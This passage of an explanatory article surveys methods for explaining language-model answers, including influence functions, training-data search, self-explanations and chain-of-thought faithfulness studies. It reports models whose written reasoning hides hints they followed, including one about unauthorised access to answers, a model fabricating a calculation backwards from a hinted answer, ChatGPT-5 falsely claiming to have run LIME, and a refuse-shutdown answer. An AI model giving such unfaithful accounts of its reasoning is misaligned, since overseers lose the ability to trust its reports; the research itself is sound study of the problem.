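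influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The symbol θ stands for the model's trained weights, z for a training text and f for whatever needs explaining, such as the logarithm of the probability of "8". Reading from the right:

- ∇L(z, θ) lists how much the model's error on the training text would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training pushes the weights the other way, hence the minus sign.
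- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error on all the training data curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the shift in directions where other texts hold the weights in place.
- ∇f(θ) lists how much f would change if each weight increased slightly.

The product estimates how fast f would rise if the text were given more weight in training. Dividing by the number of training texts gives the effect of adding one more copy. In an invented example with a single-weight model, ∇L is −6, H is 4 and ∇f is 2, so the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−6) = 3. With 1,000 training texts, adding one more copy of the text would raise f by about 0.003.

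A real model's Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to invert exactly. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used an approximation that worked on models with up to 52 billion weights.

In one test, researchers looked for the training texts behind an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Larger models generally drew on texts related in meaning to the answer, even if they shared few words with it.

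Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many texts. A text had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, so a page that mentioned eight legs before spiders might have contributed almost nothing to the "8".

The influence-function study examined models only after pre-training and searched only a fraction of the training data. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes training has reached a unique best set of weights, which doesn't happen with large networks. Earlier researchers had found that influence functions predict the effects of retraining poorly.

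Later results are mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed badly in most settings, partly because a model's weights can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise cites studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting training examples.

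Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small models without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. From this they knew which sentences the models had learned the fact or pattern from, and could check whether influence functions found them. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern, and the results varied with the task, the model size and the approximation used.

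Other researchers check whether the highest-scoring documents state the fact in question. In one study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, documents supporting the fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a document can state a fact without being the one the model learned it from. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite evidence that models can recall some facts even when no training text mentions both things involved, possibly by generalising from related facts.

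### Searching the training data for matching text

Finding text that matches an answer takes much less computation than estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has made their training data public. The tool searches all 3.2 billion training documents, about 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

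OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data and keeps those that are long or contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by the keywords they share with the conversation. The word-for-word search is fast because the institute has sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the program can find a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

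In one example, OLMo writes that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace shows web pages containing those words. In another, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", from a story in the style of Tolkien, also appears in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Such a match can show a user that a phrase is less original than it looks.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the response. Many pages may contain the sentence about the Space Needle, and OLMoTrace picks ten at random if there are more than ten. Removing any one of them from the training data would probably not change the response. The model might also have put the sentence together from pages that express the same fact in other words. Showing that a document mattered would require retraining the model without it, or at least reliably estimating the result.

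The absence of a match doesn't rule a document out either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, so the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens often no longer ranked first. A verbatim search is useless for an answer as short as "8" because the character appears in an enormous number of documents.

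### Who can trace an answer

OLMoTrace would work for any model, but it requires all of the model's training data, which most developers do not publish. Influence functions require the training data and the model's weights. ContextCite requires neither, but it needs the probability of the original answer after each deletion, which users of commercial chatbots generally can't see. These users can open the cited page and check whether it supports the claim, but usually only the developer can find out whether the page affected the answer, or search for the training texts behind the answer.

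## Explanations a model writes after answering

Few users can test which documents or training texts produced an answer, but anyone can ask the model why it gave that answer. If a user asks Claude why it answered "8" to the spider question, Claude might reply, "Spiders spin webs, and spiders have eight legs." This reply is a self-explanation, an account of an answer by the model that gave it.

The program writes this reply the same way it wrote the "8", one token at a time, but the conversation now ends with "Why?" Unlike MYCIN, it has no readable record of its steps to consult. If a developer edited the conversation so that Claude appeared to have answered "6", the program would follow the same procedure to explain the 6.

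Some of the original computation is still available, however, when the model writes its explanation. As it writes each new token, attention can draw on the activations at earlier positions, including those that led to the "8". If the network formed an internal state for "spider", the model can use that state in its explanation. But the training text also contains many pages on how many legs spiders have, and the model could write the same explanation from what it learned there, without using that state.

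### How people explain their own choices

People also give reasons for their choices that turn out to be wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, almost all said it had not.

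Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often infer the causes of their own choices from general beliefs about why people make such choices, rather than observing those causes directly. They supported this with studies in which outsiders who had only read a description of the situation named much the same causes as the participants. Such an inference is correct whenever the obvious cause is also the real one, so a person can be right about their reasons without special knowledge of them.

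The same could be true of a language model. An accurate self-explanation would show that the model had insight into itself only if it was more accurate than an outsider's guess.

### Predicting a model's next answer from its explanation

In older tests of self-explanations, researchers put a misleading hint in the question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Recent models rarely follow such hints, so these tests now detect few unfaithful explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

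In one task, a model reads a description of a patient and decides whether the patient has heart disease. One patient is a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain, normal blood pressure and normal cholesterol. Suppose the model answers "no" and explains that he is fairly young for heart disease. A second model, the predictor, reads this and guesses how the first model will answer for an otherwise identical man in his sixties. The explanation suggests that the answer will change to "yes". If it does, the explanation was a good guide to how the model decides. If the explanation had mentioned only the normal blood pressure, the predictor would probably have expected another "no" and been wrong.

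The predictor makes one guess without the explanation and another with it, because it can often guess correctly from the medical facts alone. Mayne and colleagues then calculate what share of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean the predictor was always right with the explanations, and a negative gain would mean they made it less accurate.

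The result depends on how much the question changes. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from earlier research in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. This explanation is not enough to predict whether the model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't include the model's estimate for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues therefore used pairs of cases that differed in at most two features. They took most of the cases from existing datasets because invented changes can produce patients who make no medical sense.

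They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who might resign, people's incomes, a bank's marketing campaign and moral dilemmas. The models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and five other models or members of those families acted as predictors. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain on the formula above ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

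Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. The subject mattered more than size, with an average gain of 42.8% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. One example was a dilemma in which a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

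The researchers found little sign of a hidden bias in most of the data, although that example looks like one. When models predicted a person's income, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in race, sex or age had no effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

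Chance accounts for some of the errors, since a model that answers the same question differently each time can't be predicted perfectly. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly and estimated that the highest possible gain was 77.8% for one and 91% for the other. The two models' actual gains were about 35%, so most of the shortfall must have another cause.

### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

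Mayne and colleagues also made a comparison much like Nisbett and Wilson's with outsiders. They replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, then measured the gain again for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
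| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was always more useful than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. That is reasonable, but the table shows that another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The explanations were useful mostly because they gave a sensible account of why any capable model would choose that answer.

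The remaining tenth may not come from observing the computation either. Most of the models wrote out some reasoning before answering, which they could consult when explaining their answers. The Gemma models did not, and their advantage was the smallest, though still statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues point out in a summary of their work that a model might also have learned general facts about its own behaviour during training. Similarly, a person who knows that they tend to buy the cheapest wine can explain a purchase better than a stranger could, without remembering how they chose.

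### Comparing the words behind the answer with the words behind the explanation

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used attribution to look for a gap between a model's answers and its explanations. They scored each word of a question by how much it contributed to the answer, then by how much it contributed to the explanation. They counted it against the explanation if the two depended on different words.

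They did this for more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions by two small Llama models, with about five explanations for each answer. The average agreement between the two rankings, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.11 to 0.22 when they scored the words with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a version of integrated gradients. The rankings agreed no better for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

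Explanations of a single answer could differ widely. In one example, the model chose "windy", mainly because of the words "windy" and "sails". Its best explanation described wind filling the sails, while its worst was mostly about calm seas.

These figures are hard to interpret, because writing a paragraph is a different task from choosing an option and may depend on different words even when the paragraph is true. The two attribution methods also ranked the same explanation as the best of five only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Admoni and colleagues infer that the methods measure different kinds of importance. If so, a low score from either one is weak evidence that a particular explanation is unfaithful.

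### Asking a model which details mattered

A more direct approach is to ask the model which details mattered and then change them. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) applies this to deciding whether two records describe the same thing, a task companies often face when they combine databases. For instance, a model might have to distinguish a Nikon D850 camera from a Nikon D750.

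The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B to score how much each part of the records had contributed to the decision. To check the scores, they deleted a growing share of the parts, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how well the model could still match records. If the scores are right, performance should drop quickly. Average performance across the deletions was between 0.15 and 0.32 when the researchers followed the models' own scores for whole fields, such as a product's name or price. It was below 0.1 when they used methods that find the important parts by altering the records and rerunning the model.

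They also asked each model to edit the records to reverse its decision. For edits to whole fields, the models' own suggestions worked 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for the methods based on repeated runs. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* reports that models asked for an edit that would change their answer usually made one much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such edit, they usually made one too small to work.

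The comparison favours the methods based on repeated runs, since they produce their scores by altering the input and watching the result, and the researchers graded the scores in the same way. These methods also need many runs of the model, while a self-explanation needs only one. But the models' scores had another fault that does not depend on this comparison. When the researchers reworded the request, Claude and Llama often ranked the fields quite differently, although they were supposed to be explaining the same decision.

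Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had calculated the scores. In most of its 20 replies, ChatGPT-5 claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas. It had not run LIME, which would have required it to answer many altered versions of the question. Such claims are confabulations, meaning false but fluent statements offered as reports of something real. In several replies, ChatGPT-5 called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama named a different method from one reply to the next. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb, giving positive scores to fields where the records differed, and stated that it had not run LIME. Its account was more believable, but the researchers did not establish that it was true.

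These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, because self-explanations can be better than no explanation and still be worse than an experiment on the model. They can also help decide which experiments to run. Teofili and colleagues built a method that alters only the details a model has named as important, and found it about as accurate as a full search with as little as a tenth of the computation. Randl et al. (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had a model suggest several edits and then ran it on each to see which changed its answer. This was 16 times faster on average than calculating SHAP scores.

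### Self-explanations compared with highlighted text

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanations with attributions on reading comprehension. Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each answered a question about a Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted how the model would answer another question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. To make the attributions comparable with written explanations, they put the most influential word or sentence into a fixed phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

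| Explanation given to the predictor | Change in correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| An explanation by the model after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Reasoning by the model before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

When another model rewrote the most influential evidence as a smoother sentence, the improvement was only 1.7 to 2.4 points.

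The explanations written after the answer may have been true even though they helped only a little. Hong and Roth's second question could be about a different part of the passage, and a true account of why a model gave one date may not help much to predict which name it will give next. Mayne and colleagues changed at most two details of a case, so the original explanation was more likely to still apply to the changed case.

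The large benefit from reasoning before the answer also needs some caution. In one example where it helped, the reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, the subject of the second question, so the predictor could have read the answer there. One model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers, though less well, so a large part of that reasoning was information about the passage.

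### Training models to mention what changed their answers

If models do not reliably report what affected an answer, developers could try to train them to do so. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) started with questions such as why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The possible answers were that Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take the credit. The researchers then inserted a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation should mention the new word if it changes the model's answer and leave it out otherwise.

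They rewarded two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, whenever an explanation followed this rule. They measured success as the correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For a model that mentions the inserted word half the time, a correlation of 0.536 would mean following the rule in about 77% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing.

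Cheah and colleagues also trained versions of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their decision. These models became fairly good at this, with correlations of about 0.54 and 0.55, but they still failed to mention the word when they had to write an explanation.

The improvement from the rewards has limits. The researchers labeled words as influential by testing the models before training, and they acknowledge that a trained model may have changed its answers to fit those labels instead of describing its decisions better. The explanations also became shorter, which reduces the risk of mentioning an irrelevant word but gives readers less information. Llama's training on inserted words carried over only weakly to a different kind of influence, such as a remark that a teacher believes the answer is A (correlation 0.178), and Qwen's did not carry over.

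Admoni and colleagues trained models to prefer explanations that depended on the same words as the answer. For the larger Llama model on one set of questions, average agreement measured with the attribution method LIME rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and accuracy hardly changed. Training the model to imitate its best explanations, without showing it the worst ones, lowered agreement to 0.11. The gains mostly disappeared when the researchers used a different attribution method, so the models had learned to do well on one measure of faithfulness without becoming more faithful in general.

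In *Faithful Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) use an attribution method to find the words that mattered to the answer. Without any training, they then adjust the model's attention to concentrate on those words while it writes the explanation. They report significant improvements across several models and sets of questions. The explanation depends on the attribution method being right, because the model is partly putting that method's results into words.

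### Whether "why?" asks for a cause or a justification

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to treat a model's explanation as a report of how it reached its answer, because the model writes both by the same process and has no access to information about that process. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer itself, and that models tend to agree with their users.

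The first argument is inconclusive because the same process could produce a true report if it drew on what remained of the earlier computation, which attention makes possible. The experiments provide weak evidence that models have some access to that computation. Models explained themselves slightly better than outsiders did, and Cheah and colleagues trained models to detect which words had changed their answers. Neither result is conclusive, since a different model trained on the same examples might also have learned which words tend to change answers.

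Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that current tests do not suit self-explanations. A model may answer the same question differently each time, or change its answer because of a missing comma. It may also rely on what it learned in training, so that deleting words from the question does not change the answer. These are good reasons to distrust a single run or a single deletion. But if a comma changed the answer and the explanation did not mention it, the explanation was incomplete. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that an explanation is unfaithful if it attributes the answer to certain words and removing them leaves the answer unchanged.

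Their objections apply less to the test of predicting a model's next answer. They set that test aside in a footnote, saying it rests on the same ideas of faithfulness and plausibility. Mayne and colleagues changed the facts of a case without deleting any and estimated how much of the error came from random variation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate. A model could, for example, set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This works when the doctor can check the argument against the patient's records, because it then does not matter how the model arrived at it. But they also hold that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their recommendation. It would be more accurate to say that faithfulness matters only for some decisions,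 such as a hospital's choice of whether to trust the model with its next thousand patients, which depends on knowing how the model reaches its answers.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defends self-explanations on the grounds that someone who asks "Why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, rather than a list of activations. A model can often supply such reasons. Choi argues that people also explain their remarks by giving reasons, not by describing their neurons.

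This is right about the spider question, where people usually want only a justification. The comparison with people is also fair, but it supports Choi's case less than it seems to. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could not be expected to describe their neurons, but they were wrong to deny that the position of the stockings had affected their choice, an ordinary fact that a simple experiment could reveal.

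Justifications are less satisfactory when the facts do not settle the answer. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures is a respectable justification for letting the car continue straight, and philosophers have defended similar principles. But someone who asked the model to explain its choice would expect the principle to apply when the men and women changed places, and it did not. Similarly, if a job applicant asks why a model rejected her, a list of sound reasons for preferring another candidate would not tell her whether she would have got the job if she had been a man.

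Her question is about causes, but answering it does not require describing the network. Choi contrasts justifications with accounts of the mechanism, which leaves out explanations that identify the facts about a case that would have changed the decision had they been different. A model can state these explanations in ordinary language, and a tester can check them by changing those facts in the application and running the model again.

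## Reasoning a model writes before answering

Suppose Claude reads the spider question and writes "The animal is a spider, and spiders have eight legs" before it answers. It might have written the same sentence afterwards if a user had asked why. But because the sentence comes first, Claude computes the answer from text that includes it, so the word "spider" can help produce the "8". Researchers call this kind of reasoning before an answer a chain of thought. Developers get it by telling a model to think step by step, or by training "reasoning models" that do so routinely.

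A chain of thought is more likely to explain an answer than a rationale written afterward, because only text that comes before the answer can have caused it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is the square root of 169, or 13 cm, and then adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30. When it reaches the sum, the "13" is already in the text and attention can draw on it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes parts of the attention mechanism that carry interim results forward in this way, so that the text serves as an external memory. This helps because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do for each token, and writing down an intermediate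 result lets it continue from that result.

### Two routes from the question to the answer

The question stays in the prompt while the model writes, and attention can still reach it directly. There are therefore two routes to the answer:

question → written reasoning → answer

question → answer

Claude can complete the sentence about webs and legs with "8" without writing any reasoning first. If it first writes a sentence about spiders, its answer of "8" may or may not depend on that sentence. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes the general point that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it.

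Even when the answer does come from the written reasoning, the text doesn't describe the computation that produced each word of that reasoning. If some feature of the prompt had led the model to write "The animal is an insect", the answer "6" would have followed from that sentence, but a reader would not have learned what led the model to write it.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

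Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for a new question, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models defended the chosen option on its merits and never mentioned the pattern.

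The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as a test of whether the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. The result is a little ambiguous on that point, because when a model argued for the wrong letter, the pattern may have changed the argument, and the argument may then have produced the answer. In that case the reasoning was a cause of the answer but still a poor explanation of it, since a reader would have thought the model chose the option for its content.

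In April 2025 Anthropic published a similar experiment on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answer and could decide whether to use it.

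They counted only the cases in which a model had used the hint. In the usual version of this test, which *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out, the researcher asks the question without a hint, picks one of the options that the model did not choose, and asks again with a hint in favour of that option. The rate is then

rate = (answers that switched to the hinted option and whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

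For example, if a hint changed 200 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 50 of those 200, the rate would be 25%. The other 800 answers would not count.

Averaged over hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For hints like the one about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Brevity can't explain the omissions, because reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

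The 25% means that when Anthropic knew of a particular influence on an answer, Claude's reasoning usually left it out. Most everyday questions contain no hint, so the figure does not imply that three-quarters of Claude's everyday reasoning is false. The rate also depends on the hint and the model. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning.

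Anthropic tried to raise the rate by training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also report more of what affected it. Mentions increased at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, it rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints favoured. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. Anthropic illustrates this with a question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer, where a hint favours "fish" and the model writes a long argument for that answer.

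*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's remark might lead a model to reconsider option C and find a good argument for it, which the model might then report accurately in its reasoning. But someone who asks why the model chose C rather than D would still want to know that it would have chosen D without the remark.

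Newer models make the same omission. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, put 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they added a hint saying that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanation mentioned the hint in 51% of cases. The other two models' explanations almost never did, although the program that searched for mentions may have missed subtle ones.

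Afolabi and colleagues also repeated the answer-position test, using example questions whose correct answer was always B. When B was wrong for the new question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. The bias that Turpin and colleagues exploited had practically disappeared, at least on these questions, but the models still followed other influences that their explanations left out.

### The same answer to opposite questions

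Ordinary users may not put hints in their questions, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any. They asked models to compare two things, such as whether one film came out later than another, and then asked the same question with the two swapped. The correct answer must be yes to one question and no to the other.

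Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. For the first question, it reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. For the second, it reasoned that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, but they contradict each other.

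The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On all the questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5%.
- The correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

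| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet represents two pairs. The same model left out Anthropic's hints three times out of four, but the results are compatible because they have different denominators. Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including those in which the model had no strong lean to report. A low rate in their test shows that a model seldom contradicts itself in this way, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would report a lean if it had one.

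Chance explains some of the results. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions. The researchers also consider that rewording a question might change the facts a model recalls, so that its reasoning is faithful but based on different facts. As preliminary evidence against this, they could partly detect the lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

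More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when it could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,024. With the smaller limit, it sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but with the larger one it made up reasons for answering yes or no.

### Omitted causes, false causes and idle steps

In most of the failures seen in these experiments, the model left out a cause of its answer. Written reasoning can also state a false cause or include steps that have no effect on the answer. To illustrate an omission, Barez and colleagues imagine adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt for the triangle problem. The model works through the problem as before, then copies the 32 at the end without mentioning where it came from.

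The reasoning a model writes can give a false account of how it reached its answer. In one example, Anthropic's researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem along with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. By tracing the computation inside the network, the researchers found that the model had not calculated the cosine. It had worked backwards from 4 and chosen 0.8 because that value would lead there.

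A reasoning step can be correct and still have no effect on the model's answer. For example, a model might have seen the triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 so often in training that it could give the perimeter without using Pythagoras' theorem, even if it applies the theorem correctly in its written reasoning.

Written steps that play no part in producing the model's answer do no harm to a student learning geometry, but they would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the model can handle unfamiliar triangles. An omission is serious if the missing factor would have changed the answer, but every summary also leaves out many details that would not have changed it.

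The three failures require different tests. Adding a hint can reveal an omission, and editing the reasoning can reveal an idle step. Detecting a false cause usually requires looking inside the network, though the text alone is occasionally enough. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made a mistake and later continued as if they had not. In Barez and colleagues' illustration, a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. Following the written steps would give a different answer from the model's.

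### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a direct test for reasoning steps that don't affect the answer. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn and had it answer from what was left. If the answer no longer changes after the second sentence of six, the remaining four were probably unnecessary. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the same researchers also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and reworded it. In the triangle problem, a tester could change the third side from 13 to 14. A model that relies on the text should then answer 31, while one that still answers 30 must have got the 13 from somewhere else.

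On medical questions, the reasoning a model writes often seems to have little effect on its answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of 14 models on four sets of such questions. Corrupting the reasoning typically left accuracy unchanged, and the models did no better when they reasoned first than when they answered directly. These findings are consistent, because a model that can answer without written reasoning does not need to rely on it.

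Another measure in the same study is less convincing. The researchers changed the questions in ways that should matter to a doctor, and in 72.9% of cases the reasoning did not incorporate the new evidence and the answer did not change. They treat this as their main measure of unfaithfulness. But if the model ignored the evidence, reasoning that also ignored it explained the answer accurately. The figure is a good reason to distrust the models' medical judgment, but it does not show that their reasoning misrepresents how they reached their answers.

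In a variation, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five steps of reasoning, each with a quotation from the question. They then blanked out the quoted words in the question, one step at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, which they take as a sign that most of the steps did not cause the answer.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers edited the question, not the reasoning. Exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question in the study describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. All four point to the same rare disorder, so a model might use every clue and still give the same answer if any one were missing. The researchers also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but the difference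 was statistically clear only for ChatGPT-5, which had initially answered just eight questions wrongly.

Tests that edit the reasoning have a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning about the square root of 144. They explain that networks often have several ways to reach a result, and another can take over when one is blocked. If that happened here, the model may have used the step when it was there. They also point out that a changed answer may reflect only the oddness of the edited text, as with questions that have words missing.

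A model's higher accuracy when it reasons first is not enough to show that it used what the words say. *Opening the Black Box* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler such as dots, and models could still solve complex problems. Every extra token, whatever it is, gives the network another pass through all its layers. Barez and colleagues report that the filler worked particularly well for models with suitable training, so ordinary reasoning probably does more than the dots.

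### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. They first published the argument in July 2025 and revised it in November 2026. On their definition, a faithful chain of thought identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It does not have to include every calculation. They break this down into four conditions:

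- Causal relevance: changing a step should affect the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer should come from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
- Completeness: the reasoning should include every critical cause.
- Soundness: the steps should follow proper standards, such as those of logic.

The last condition, soundness, is odd because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to report the bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, but they then call the four conditions jointly necessary.

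They support their conclusion with the hint experiments and an argument about architecture. A transformer does many things in parallel, while a sentence describes one thing at a time. When a model works out 24 ÷ 3, it may recall the answer, use the multiplication table for 8 and perform a division all at once, even if it writes only about long division. This shows that the text must leave things out, but not that it must leave out anything important, and their own definition allows unimportant omissions. The hint experiments are better evidence because the factor missing from the text changed the answer.

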